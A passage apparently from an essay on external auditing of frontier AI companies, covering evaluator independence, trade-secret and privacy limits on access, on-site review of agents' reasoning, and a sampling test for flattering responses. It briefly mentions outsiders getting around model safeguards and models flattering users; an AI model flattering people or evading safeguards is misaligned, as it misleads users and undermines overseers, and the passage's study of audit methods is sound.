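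Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company depends on that company to invite it back. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These concerns affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though the researchers stand by their conclusions. Funding rules alone therefore can't make an evaluator independent. A legal right of access would reduce the pressure, because the evaluator would no longer need the company's goodwill to return.

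*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends several protections short of that. Evaluators would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between AI companies and auditors would have to wait before starting the new role. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

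### Reasons for refusing access

Companies say they limit access mainly to protect trade secrets, privacy and security. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary API access has allowed outsiders to extract training data, work out characteristics of a model, train cheaper imitations and find ways around safeguards. Deeper access could reveal more, so the companies' caution is at least partly justified.

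Davis and colleagues argue, however, that concerns about intellectual property have not stopped audits in other industries, and quote earlier work saying that IT auditors get full access to material on a company's operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that companies already show confidential information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. It suggests letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using AI to summarise what the company can't share.

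The investigation at OpenAI shows how such a compromise can work. The researchers read the agents' full reasoning on site and quoted more than 100 passages from it in their private report to OpenAI. OpenAI allowed 30 of these in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. Readers of the public version could still follow the argument, although they lost some of the evidence.

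Goyal and colleagues suggest that companies and auditors could also bargain over resources. In their lie-detection test, a developer could have given auditors only one hidden layer with little loss of accuracy. In their fairness test, it could have offered more queries instead of internal access. But extra queries can't replace withheld traffic if the auditor wants to know what happens to real users.

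Privacy is a better reason for withholding conversations than for withholding a model's internals. If company staff ran the auditor's questions on the traffic, as in Anthropic's pilot, the auditor would have to trust that the sample was complete. The auditor could test this, however, without reading anyone else's chats. Suppose the auditor used ordinary accounts to hold 1,000 conversations that tend to provoke flattery, and the company said it had randomly sampled 1 per cent of all traffic. About ten of these conversations should be in the sample, and the number would nearly always fall between 4 and 17. If the company could find none, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the sample.
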